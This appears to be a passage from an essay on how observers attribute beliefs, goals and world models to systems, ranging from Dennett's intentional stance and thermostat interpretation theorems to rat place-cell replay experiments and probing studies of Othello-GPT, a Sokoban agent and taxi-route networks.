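Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that beliefs can be perfectly objective even though an observer can find them only by describing a thing in a certain way. He compares three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, the observer applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. From the design stance, she assumes that it will work as its maker intended, which is how people can tell, without opening an alarm clock, when it will ring. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to notice, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

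The intentional stance works well on people and most other mammals. It also works on chess programs, because only about half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position are worth considering. Dennett concludes that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable from this stance.

This seems to attribute beliefs to too many things. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that is said to believe it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move. He replies that the stance gains nothing here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit.

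If beliefs have to be useful for prediction, they might exist only for observers who need them to predict behaviour. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. Dennett replies that these Martians could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, but would not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Those movements have something in common only when described in terms of what people believe and want. An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would work is a fact about the thing she observes.

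### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made this reply more precise. A picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90, can be described dot by dot in 900 bits. If every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, a short rule can describe it instead. If nine dots are wrong, the rule still saves many bits, because each exception takes only about ten bits to locate. If half the dots, chosen at random, are wrong, the rule saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

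By Dennett's criterion, the transition probabilities are a real pattern in the betting machine's choices. For each transition, the machine answers "more than *r*" up to some value of *r* and "at most *r*" from there on, so a single number from 0 to 10 can replace its ten answers. Listing the answers to 20,000 bets takes 20,000 bits, while describing the machine as betting on the more likely result takes about 7,000. The saving is the same whether the machine calculates its answers or looks them up, so the criterion can't distinguish these cases either.

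The saving in calculation can be much larger. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid switches on or off according to one rule about its neighbours. Someone could in principle arrange about ten trillion cells so that they worked as a computer and played chess. An observer who knew only the rule could predict the grid perfectly, but would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who recognised the chess program could predict its next move by looking for a good one, but would occasionally be wrong.

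More than one short description may fit an agent's behaviour. Suppose Brown and Jones attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to Ella. Both predict her well, each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and neither finds any regularity in his errors that would improve his account. Dennett thinks that in this case both patterns are real, and no deeper fact determines which beliefs she has. The test can still work, because two observers could disagree about the details of a creature's model while agreeing that it has one.

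Dennett had earlier called his view instrumentalism, a word usually applied to theories that treat beliefs as useful fictions. Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, notes that Dennett came to regard the label as "a tactical error". Millhouse (2021) proposes a more strongly realist criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the pattern is genuine, a short program can do the interpreting.

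### Attributing beliefs to a thermostat

Besides predicting a system's behaviour, an observer who can see its internal states can choose an interpretation map, which assigns each state a belief about the environment, and check whether those beliefs change sensibly as the system receives new information. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a consistent map using beliefs about what is possible rather than probabilities.

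At each step the system acts, the environment changes and sends back a signal, and the system's internal state changes in response. Suppose a person knows only that the environment is in one of the states in a set *B*. After action *a* and signal *s*, she can work out which states it might be in now:

update(*B*, *a*, *s*) = every state *z′* that *a* could have produced from some state in *B* while sending signal *s*

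If ψ(*x*) is the belief that the map assigns to internal state *x*, and the signal changes *x* to *x′*, the map is consistent when

update(ψ(*x*), *a*, *s*) ⊆ ψ(*x′*)

for every internal state and every signal. The new belief may include more possibilities than the evidence leaves open, since a reasoner is allowed to forget. It may not exclude any possibility that the evidence leaves open.

For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees might have two internal states, On and Off. At each step, the heating warms the room by one degree if the thermostat is On, and the room cools by one degree if it is Off. The sensor then signals "cold" if the room is below 20 degrees and "warm" otherwise. A cold signal puts the thermostat in On, and a warm one puts it in Off. An observer could interpret On as the belief that the room is at 18 or 19 degrees, and Off as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

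| State and attributed belief | Possible temperatures after one step | Signal | What a reasoner could conclude | New state and attributed belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On: 18 or 19 | 19 or 20 | Cold | 19 | On: 18 or 19 |
| On: 18 or 19 | 19 or 20 | Warm | 20 | Off: 20 or 21 |
| Off: 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 | Cold | 19 | On: 18 or 19 |
| Off: 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 | Warm | 20 | Off: 20 or 21 |

In every row, the reasoner's conclusion falls within the next attributed belief, so the map is consistent. A careful person would know the temperature exactly after one step, but a device with two states can't store that much.

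Consistency does exclude some maps. If the observer swapped the two beliefs, On would mean 20 or 21 degrees. Heating would bring the room to 21 or 22, and the warm signal would put the thermostat in Off. But the map would then assign the thermostat the belief that the room was at 18 or 19.

Virgo and colleagues prove that every successful regulator has a consistent map. The observer first chooses which conditions count as good, such as a room temperature between 18 and 21 degrees. She then looks for a set of combinations of internal state and temperature that all count as good and never lead to a combination outside the set. A system is a good regulator if such a set exists. Here, the set could pair the internal state On with 18 or 19 degrees and Off with 20 or 21. The belief attributed to each internal state is the list of temperatures that appear with it in the set. The beliefs update consistently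 because no combination leads out of the set, and they always imply that the goal is being met because every combination in the set is good.

Virgo and colleagues stress that much of this comes from the observer, who chooses the system's boundary, its goal and the way it is supposed to achieve that goal. The set in the example could also include On with 20 degrees and Off with 19, since the room would still stay within the range. On would then mean "18 to 20" and Off "19 to 21", and nothing about the thermostat determines which map is correct.

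The observer can even choose a different environment. Biehl and Virgo (2022) point out in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* that attributed beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct. The swapped map becomes consistent if the observer supposes that On runs a cooler and that the signal called "cold" arrives when the room is at 20 degrees or above. Under that interpretation, the thermostat updates its beliefs about the room correctly, even though they are false.

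Dennett noted that a simple thermostat's states are only loosely tied to temperature, since the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He imagined adding an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other environments where the device would work. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, although others remain possible in principle. An observer should therefore be more confident about the beliefs of a creature with many senses and many kinds of action than about those of a single cell.

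### Beliefs that hardly say anything

The theorem of Virgo and colleagues also covers a doorstop, which holds the door without sensing anything or changing state. Its single internal state is assigned one belief, that the door is in one of the conditions in the chosen set. The belief never changes, and it is consistent because the door never leaves the set. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue and affect where she looks next. Most systems of interest lie between the two, and Virgo and colleagues do not yet offer a measure of how trivial a model is.

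The thermostat's beliefs are less trivial than the doorstop's, but they don't meet the test's model condition. Its internal state carries information about the present temperature, but nothing in it corresponds to the rule that heating raises the temperature by one degree per step. The observer supplied that rule, and would have to write a new one if someone installed a weaker boiler, even though the thermostat itself would be unchanged.

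Updating these beliefs also differs from revision. The belief about the temperature changes at every step, but the rule that connects heating to temperature never does. If a signal arrives that the attributed belief had ruled out, the update set is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so any new belief counts as consistent under the definition, even though the system's prediction has failed completely.

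An observer can account for revision by treating the rule as something the system is uncertain about. If a thermostat records how long the room takes to warm up, the observer can include the boiler's strength in the hidden state. The recorded time then represents a belief about what heating will do, and that belief changes when the room warms slowly one morning. This interpretation depends on the recorded time, which an ordinary thermostat doesn't store.

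### A goal for every behaviour

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ignore a system's internal states and start from its policy. They attribute to the system beliefs about an environment in which an event called success may occur, and ask whether any other policy would give a better chance of succeeding at least once there. If none would, the observer may treat the system as a rational agent with those beliefs and success as its goal.

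Any system can be described as optimal, because an observer can suppose that success is certain whatever the system does. McGregor and colleagues also prove that if a system always does the same thing after the same history, there is an environment and a goal for which its behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour. The observer need only suppose that any departure from what the system does would make success impossible. A random system can't be uniquely optimal, because if two actions are equally good, always choosing one of them is just as good as choosing between them at random.

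Checking whether a system's behaviour is the best way to achieve something is not enough to detect an agent, because a falling rock would also pass. This has been described as a kind of no-go theorem. The theorem about agents with many goals avoids this difficulty because the observer sets the goals, and most policies would fail at them.

McGregor and colleagues doubt that contrived goals will often help to explain anything, but their framework provides no way to rank one attribution above another. Dennett's criterion gives a reason to reject the contrived goal in the proof. That goal contains a complete copy of the system's policy, so a description that uses it is no shorter than a list of what the system does.

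They suspect that a better ranking might come from the limits of real systems, and consider a version of a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple form, he must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. He fails if he always turns off or never does. His best policy is to turn off with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds one time in four. An observer who knew about his memory could explain his random choices by a simple goal.

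Even when an agent has a sensible goal, its beliefs aren't easy to read from its behaviour. Suppose a woman leaves a message for a friend at a mountain hut. He will find it with probability 0.9 and then take the north path. If he misses it, he will take the south path. If she cares only that he gets the message, she should look for him on the south path, since on the north path he already has it. To an observer who thought she wanted to meet him, she would seem convinced that he had gone south. McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that an optimal agent's behaviour always fits beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, provided the observer assumes that the agent acts as if it has not yet succeeded.

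### Rocks, walls and computation

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about computation since the 1980s. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves through a limited number of states by fixed rules. Suppose an automaton without inputs goes through the states A, B, A, B in four minutes. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical condition each minute. If we define A as the rock's condition in the first or third minute, and B as its condition in the second or fourth, the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. In 1990 John Searle wrote that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the same structure as the program.

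If they were right, saying that a brain computes predictions would be no more informative than saying that a wall does. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have moved to the right state had it started in a different one or received a different input. Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did, and not what it would have done under other conditions, such as a cloudy morning.

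Chalmers found that this requirement was still too weak. A rock with a clock and a dial attached could satisfy it for any automaton without inputs, because each dial setting would start a separate series of physical states, which an observer could label however she liked. He therefore required each state to have several parts, like the contents of a computer's memory, rather than being a single number, like a dial setting. Each part of the next state must depend on parts of the present one in the way the program specifies.

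The newer theorems already include much of the counterfactual requirement that Chalmers asked for. A consistent map has to work for every signal the thermostat could receive, and a policy covers every history the system could encounter. This rules out labels that someone made up after the event, but it still allows trivial interpretations, such as a description of a doorstop that attributes almost nothing to it and would be true in all those cases.

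The requirement that states have parts is more useful for the test. In a navigator with a map, one stored item corresponds to the bridge and another to the ring road, and changing the first alters every route over the bridge without affecting the other routes. Millhouse's criterion supports the same judgement, because a short program could translate the navigator's memory into a map of the town, while a program that translated Searle's wall into WordStar would have to specify the correspondence separately for each moment.

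### Comparing agents with devices

If an observer can describe everything as an agent, she can still ask whether this works better than another description. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. A device, in their sense, responds to its inputs according to a rule, while an agent does what best serves a goal. The observer calculates how probable the behaviour would be if the system were one of the agents on her list, and how probable if it were one of the devices. If she begins by considering agents and devices equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

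P(agent | behaviour) = *M*agent / (*M*agent + *M*device)

where each *M* is the probability of the behaviour, averaged over the list.

One test used a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Suppose the triangle takes 20 steps in a straight line to the red balloon, and each step is the single best move towards red but a poor move for reaching the other balloons.

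An agent may make mistakes, and the observer doesn't know how often, so she treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This gives the first correct move a probability of 1/2. After one correct move, the next has a probability of 2/3, then 3/4, and so on:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 20/21 = 1/21

Red was only one of four possible goals, so *M*agent is about 1/4 × 1/21 = 1/84. The other three goals add almost nothing.

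A device chooses its move according to its context, which consists of its last move and what is in front of it. If all 20 steps have the same context, the observer starts by giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. After the triangle has made one move, she gives the same move a probability of 2/5, then 3/6, and so on:

*M*device = 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 20/23 = (3! × 20!) / 23! = 1/1,771

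The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore

(1/84) / (1/84 + 1/1,771) ≈ 0.95

The agents do better because a goal specifies in advance which move to expect, whereas the observer has to watch a device to learn which move it usually makes.

The answer depends heavily on the list of devices. Suppose the observer has seen many rolling balls and adds a device that repeats its last move, again with an unknown error rate. This device gives the 20 steps a probability of 1/21, four times as high as *M*agent, because *M*agent averages over the balloons the triangle might want. If half the weight on devices goes to the new one, *M*device rises to about 0.024 and the probability of agency falls to 33%. Giving it a quarter of the weight already lowers the probability of agency to just below 50%.

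An experimenter can overcome this by moving the balloon. Suppose that after the 20 steps she puts it directly to one side of the triangle, so that turning towards it is the only best move, and the triangle does so. If the triangle is an agent that wants the red balloon, the probability of that turn was 21/22. If it is a device that repeats its last move, the probability was only 1/66, because the turn would be a mistake, and one of three it could have made. This single turn raises the probability of agency from 33% to 97%, whereas twenty more steps in a straight line would have barely changed it.

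The experiments of Orseau and colleagues gave mostly sensible results. The calculation classified a triangle that ran in circles or followed walls as a device, and one that went straight to a balloon as an agent. It still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. When the triangle moved at random, neither description fitted well, but the calculation favoured a device with a probability of 92%. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description fitted better if the observer assumed that agents keep the same goal, but the agent description fitted much better once the observer allowed the goal to change.

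One way to limit the observer's influence is to include every device that a computer program could describe, with more weight on shorter programs. Some of these programs are planners, which work out the best way to reach a goal and then do it. A device description can therefore score worse than an agent description by at most a fixed amount, the penalty for including the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would give planners less weight.

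McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, object that the method needs well-defined classes of agents and non-agents before it can begin, and question whether an observer can in principle tell them apart in this way. Being an agent in this sense would also not be enough to pass the test, because a system can be easy to predict from its goal without predicting anything itself. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network is most simply described as wanting to win, but it can choose strong moves without searching ahead.

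### Is agency relative to a frame?

All these methods assume that someone has already chosen what to count as the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is only one of four choices an observer has to make. They start from a 2009 account of agency by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) recounts that Barandiaran and colleagues had complained that many definitions of agency leave words such as "sensing" and "goal" undefined. In Abel and colleagues' version of the account, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer can't establish any of these without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call the four choices together a reference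 frame.

An observer can draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings in different places. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person who acts and senses with it, or as part of the surroundings. In an artificial agent, the observer can draw the boundary around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and this choice can change quantities such as the best possible policy.

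Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes. A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball seems to be pushed, while a bird flapping its wings does the pushing itself. The procedure that Kenton and colleagues applied to the mouse similarly depends on which variables the observer chooses.

Observers can ascribe goals at least as freely as models. They could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. A version of this problem is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, where a goal that values every outcome equally is compatible with any behaviour. An observer needs a further principle, such as Dennett's appeal to usefulness, to call one goal meaningful and another not.

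Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A policy that gives a different action for each input adapts to its inputs, but it is also a fixed rule, because the same input always produces the same action.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective and therefore not an objective feature of a system. But a feature can be both relative and objective. A passenger sitting on a moving train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and both statements are objectively true. Likewise, a navigator can fail the revision condition on its own, while the larger system that includes the engineers who update its map meets it.

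The comparison with motion supports Abel and colleagues only up to a point, because they have not yet defined a frame mathematically or said how to choose one, whereas physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. The objection remains serious as long as a rolling rock is an agent in some permitted frame. Virgo and colleagues mention ways to reduce this freedom of choice, such as examining every possible boundary and goal, or scoring some choices as better than others. An observer could take a living thing's continued existence as its goal, which gives her a starting point with a slime mould but not with a machine of unknown purpose.

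The choice of what counts as adaptation matters most for the revision condition. As with the memristors, whether a system's rule has changed depends on what counts as the rule. After a slow morning, the thermostat that records warming times responds differently to the same temperature and time of day. An observer can describe this as a change in its rule, or as the result of a fixed policy that already covers every history of mornings. Anything that learns can be described in both ways. The two descriptions imply the same behaviour in every situation, so no behavioural experiment can favour one over the other. To defend the claim that the thermostat has revised a model, an observer would have to open it, find the number it stores, and show that the failed prediction changed that number and that later predictions depend on it.

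## Can a model be found by looking inside?

An engineer who opened the thermostat that records warming times might find a memory location that held 40 before the slow morning and 46 after it. To decide whether this number is a prediction, she could compare it with the room's warming times over several weeks to see whether she can decode one from the other. Next, she could check that the number is there before the heating starts, because a number written afterwards would only be a record. Finally, she could change it to 90. If the boiler comes on 44 minutes earlier the next morning, the thermostat uses the number to decide when to start.

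She needs all three steps. The thermostat might also keep a log for the repair company. She could decode warming times from the log just as accurately, but altering it would not affect the boiler. Cutting the wire to the boiler would change the heating, although the wire contains no information about warming times.

Researchers apply the same steps to brains and neural networks, with hundreds of neurons or artificial units in place of the single number. Alteration is usually the hardest step in a brain, but it is easy in a neural network, where an experimenter can read and change every internal value.

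### Decoding a path from a rat's brain

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire mainly when an animal is in a particular place. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported them in rats in 1971. Suppose cell A fires 20 times a second when the rat is by the door and twice a second when it is by the window, while cell B does the reverse. In 20 milliseconds, cell A fires 0.4 times on average if the rat is by the door and 0.04 times if it is by the window. If A fires once and B is silent, that pattern is ten times as likely with the rat by the door as with the rat by the window. An observer who initially thought the two places equally likely should now give the door a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. A real decoder does this calculation for every recorded cell and every part of the room.

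When a rat pauses, cells that represent other places sometimes fire in quick succession, and the decoder turns the burst into a path. Neuroscientists call this replay, although the rat need not have taken the path before. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded from up to 250 neurons at once in four rats. In an arena two metres square with 36 wells, the rats had to find liquid chocolate at an unpredictable well, then return for more to a home well, which changed each day. For the first 19 trials of a day, the unpredictable well was never the same twice, so every journey home began at a new starting point.

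Over eight sessions, the rats produced 2,028 sequences that met the researchers' criteria. The sequences lasted about a tenth of a second on average and traced paths between 0.4 and 2 metres long. When a rat was away from home, its sequences ended at the home well more often than at any other. They also matched the path it was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. The direction the rat was facing didn't explain the match. Before journeys to other parts of the arena, the sequences followed the paths of those journeys instead, and the home well appeared in them less.

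These results cover the first two steps, since the researchers could decode a path and it preceded the behaviour. They also show that the hippocampus can join familiar places into a new route. But the arena had no walls, so a rat could head straight for its goal without working out which movements were possible. Pfeiffer and Foster left open whether the sequences would follow a route round a barrier.

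### Do the sequences guide the choice?

In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) trained four rats on a maze that made it easier to separate past goals from future choices. One of its eight arms gave a large reward until the rat had collected it between 4 and 15 times, and then the reward moved to a different arm without warning. Before each choice, the rat had to keep its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it plenty of time to plan.

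On average, a rat replayed the arm it was about to choose less than once per trial. While the rats searched for a new goal, about a fifth of their replays of distant parts of the maze were of the previous goal. Replaying an arm made a rat neither more nor less likely to visit it. When Gillespie and colleagues tried to predict from the replays whether the next choice would be correct, they did little or no better than chance. They concluded that replay helps preserve memories, particularly of rewarded places and places the rat hasn't visited recently.

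This could explain part of what Pfeiffer and Foster found. Rats in the eight-arm maze consistently replayed the current goal more than expected only after they had found reward there at least five times, and rats in the open arena also repeatedly found reward at the home well. But past reward doesn't so easily explain why the sequences also matched journeys to other places.

Other studies are similarly divided. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* describes an experiment in which trained rats, just before choosing between two paths, were more likely to replay the correct one. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* found that most replay in a maze with electric shocks occurred between trials and didn't favour the safe arm over the dangerous one. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues,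 2023) found evidence of both functions in people. Replay of possible future paths increased before a choice when planning was more useful, while replay after the outcome favoured paths the person had recently visited less often.

*The hippocampus as a generative model* suggests that replay may train a model for later use without determining the next choice. If so, the replay sequences would still be evidence that a rat has a model, but not that it is predicting the result of its next choice.

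### Sweeps towards the goal

Place cells also fire in sequence while a rat is moving. Six to twelve times a second, activity sweeps from cells for places near the rat to cells for places further away. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, analysed 137,651 of these sweeps from five rats on a maze of separate platforms. A rat waited on one platform until the experimenters raised two neighbouring ones, then chose between them. The rat often had to approach the goal indirectly and turned around while it waited, so the researchers could distinguish the direction of the goal from the directions in which the rat was moving and facing.

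The sweeps pointed mainly towards the remembered goal, even when the rat was moving away from it. They pointed there more strongly before correct choices than before mistakes, after allowing for the rat's distance from the goal. These results fit a role in planning better than those from the eight-arm maze, but they are correlational. The sweeps were also unrelated to the direction the rat moved next, and during the wait the rat didn't yet know which platforms it would be offered. The sweeps may therefore work more like a compass needle pointing to the goal than like a simulation of each available move. The rat could then choose the platform closer to that direction without predicting what would follow from either choice.

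The recordings also provide some evidence about revision. When the experimenters moved the goal, the sweeps favoured the new location over the old one. In the eight-arm maze, where a missing reward was the only sign that the goal had changed, the rats stopped favouring the old arm within a few trials but kept replaying it through at least two more goal changes. Their choices therefore didn't improve simply because the content of their replay had changed.

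### Altering the activity

Most replay happens during ripples, brief bursts of fast rhythmic activity in the hippocampus. Deceuninck, Kloosterman and de la Prida (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, built a system that detected ripples and interrupted them with electrical stimulation. In one task, five rats visited four arms of a maze and then had to remember which four remained. They made no mistakes in 68% of trials with interrupted ripples, 73% of trials with delayed stimulation and 72% of trials with no stimulation. The differences were not significant, and two other memory tasks gave the same result. Earlier experiments had found that interrupting ripples slowed learning over several days, so replay may have gradual effects. The stimulation could also begin only after a ripple had been detected, so the start of a replayed sequence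 may have survived.

Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, weakened the sequences by silencing a part of the thalamus that connects the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus. The sequences before a journey favoured the goal less, but the rats' accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 89.5% without silencing, which was again not a significant difference. This is only weak evidence that the sequences are useless, because rats can learn and perform this task without a hippocampus. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can even take new routes to a familiar goal without one.

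Adding activity has produced a clearer effect than removing it. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, mice ran along a virtual track and licked at the place where they received a reward. When the researchers stimulated the place cells for that location before the mice got there, the mice licked early. Stimulating cells for the start of the track, or cells that weren't place cells, didn't make them do this. Place cells can therefore influence what an animal does. But the mice behaved as if they were already at the reward, so the researchers had altered a representation of the present rather than a prediction, which the test requires.

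A decisive experiment would insert a replay sequence leading to one arm of a maze and see whether the rat then chose or avoided that arm. Observing natural sequences is not enough, because an animal's intentions and history also affect what it replays, as *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* points out. A rat that has already decided to turn left might replay the left arm because of that decision.

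### A board inside a network

Neural networks made the missing step practical. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs, and a new disc turns over any line of opposing discs that it traps. The network received only the names of the squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict which moves could come next. After training on 20 million artificial games, it predicted an illegal move about 0.01% of the time.

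Li and colleagues then trained decoders to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's internal activity. Their best decoder misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they altered the activity until the decoder's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The network's predictions then matched the altered board closely, differing from the correct list of legal moves by about 0.12 moves on average, compared with 2.68 for predictions from the unaltered activity. The method worked even for boards that could never arise in a real game, which the network could not have memorised.

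This was an important early demonstration that a network trained only to predict sequences can develop an internal picture of what produces them. But this picture shows the current board, so it is not yet a world model in the predictive sense. Othello-GPT must work out how moves turn over discs, but it could do this with many narrow rules for particular squares, and later analysis by other researchers found signs that it does. It also had no goal, since it was trained to predict legal moves rather than to win.

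### A plan inside a network

In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked directly for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The agent had learned by a model-free method and had no built-in simulator, but its network performed several rounds of computation before each move.

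For each square, simple decoders could predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a route that the agent had not yet taken. Over successive rounds of computation, the routes developed forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and they changed when part of a route proved unworkable. The decoded plan became more accurate if the researchers made the player wait before its first move. When they added the activity that the decoders associated with a different route, the agent tended to follow that route.

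The Sokoban agent provides evidence at all three steps, and the decoded variables concern both its own actions and their effects on the boxes. This evidence comes closer to meeting the test's prediction condition than anything in Othello-GPT, and the causal evidence is stronger than any that exists for replay in rats. But the decoders recovered a plan, not a separate set of rules for what happens when the player pushes a box. An experimenter could learn more by putting ice on some squares, so that boxes slid further, and checking whether the plans changed. The network's connection strengths were fixed during play, so any revision would have to happen in its temporary activity.

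### Good directions from a bad map

Finding one accurate variable doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model is accurate. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always suggested legal turns, and a decoder could recover the current junction from their activity more than 90% of the time. By the standards of the Othello decoders, the networks seemed to have learned to track the taxi's location.

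Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the networks treated the streets consistently. Two drivers who reach the same junction by different roads have the same turns available, so a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations for both. The taxi networks often accepted different ones. When the researchers used a network's outputs to reconstruct its map, the result included streets that don't exist, some with impossible layouts. In one test, forcing detours at 1% of turns reduced successful trips from nearly 100% to about 67%.

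A network trained on random journeys had a better map and handled detours better. Real drivers' journeys and shortest routes cover only a small selection of streets, so a network trained on them gets little evidence about the rest. The taxi study is consistent with the theorems about recovering a model from a policy, because those theorems assume competence at a wide enough range of goals, and a network that fails after a small detour lacks that competence.

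In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues examined orbits. They trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to report the force on each planet. According to Newton, two bodies of masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* attract each other with a force

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

where *G* is a constant. A network that had organised its predictions around Newtonian mechanics should have needed little extra training. Instead its forces were inaccurate, and the formulas that best fitted them made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

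The network may still have had a world model as the test defines it, because a world model only has to predict. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them by a force. Newton's law becomes valuable when the situation changes. For example, someone who had learned only the usual shapes of orbits would not know where a spacecraft would go after it fired its engine. The network also took no actions, so the study could not test whether it predicted their effects.

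### What still holds for current models

The Othello, Sokoban, taxi and orbit networks were small, and each was trained for one task. The studies show that ordinary training can produce an internal board or a plan, and that a network with a faulty map can give near-perfect answers, but not how often either happens in the much larger models of 2026. In the orbit study, three leading language models of 2025 also failed to recover Newton's law from examples. Their developers have since released far more capable models, so this failure is not evidence about the current ones.

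The methods carry over to language models, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples. Removing one pattern of activity makes a model refuse far fewer requests, and adding it makes the model refuse more. Days of the week and months lie on circles within some models' activity, and the models use these circles when calculating with dates. A technique called the Jacobian lens identifies patterns that make certain words more likely later in an answer, which is evidence that a model's activity can relate to words it has not yet produced. But features that correlate with meaningful inputs sometimes have little effect on what the model does, like the thermostat's log. These results reveal parts of what a language model represents, but none of them is a complete model of how the world responds to actions.

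### Does the decoder supply the model?

A decoder is itself a trained system, so it may compute some of what researchers attribute to the network. The moves in an Othello game determine the board, so a powerful enough decoder could learn the rules and calculate the board directly from the list of moves, without the network. Richens and colleagues note that decoding usually relies on labels supplied by the researchers, which can make it unclear whether the model is in "the agent, the probe, or jointly" (the probe is the decoder). Choosing what a decoder should report is a little like choosing an interpretation map.

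Researchers can limit this problem by using a simple decoder, which can't calculate much itself, and by applying the same decoder to an untrained network. The 26% error in untrained Othello-GPT shows that Li and colleagues' decoder could not have produced its results alone. Researchers can also measure how well a decoder does when there is nothing relevant to find. Golipour and colleagues tried to tell from a rat's replay which of two arrangements of goals was in force. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but the decoder still scored about 55% when they artificially divided periods in which the goals had not changed. This makes its score of 60% on the real arrangements less impressive, although the difference was statistically significant.

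Decoding might also find a model that studying choices alone would miss because, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, an agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it.

### Do alteration tests assume their conclusion?

Richens and colleagues also object that testing for a model by alteration risks circular reasoning. Researchers usually count an alteration as successful when the agent then behaves as it should if the world had really changed in that way. But Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that only an agent with a causal model could adapt well to enough such changes, so requiring the agent to adapt comes close to assuming that it has a model.

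The objection is more serious for a definition or a proof than for an experiment. Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT would respond correctly to an altered disc. It could have kept predicting moves for the old board or produced nonsense, and either result would have counted against their interpretation. A failed alteration is harder to interpret, because the network might have no model, or the researchers might have pushed its activity so far from normal that it could no longer use the model it had.

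An alteration can change an agent's behaviour without changing a model, just as turning a steering wheel changes where a car goes even though the wheel doesn't contain a map. A better sign of a model is that one alteration has many effects that fit together, as deleting the bridge does in a navigator's map. Changing one disc in Othello-GPT similarly made some moves legal and others illegal, as the rules required. Early licking in mice is a single effect, so it reveals less about what surrounds the altered variable. Pierucci and colleagues also recommend comparing each alteration with random changes of the same size, and confirming its effects on data not used to find the variable.

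### Looking for the wrong variable

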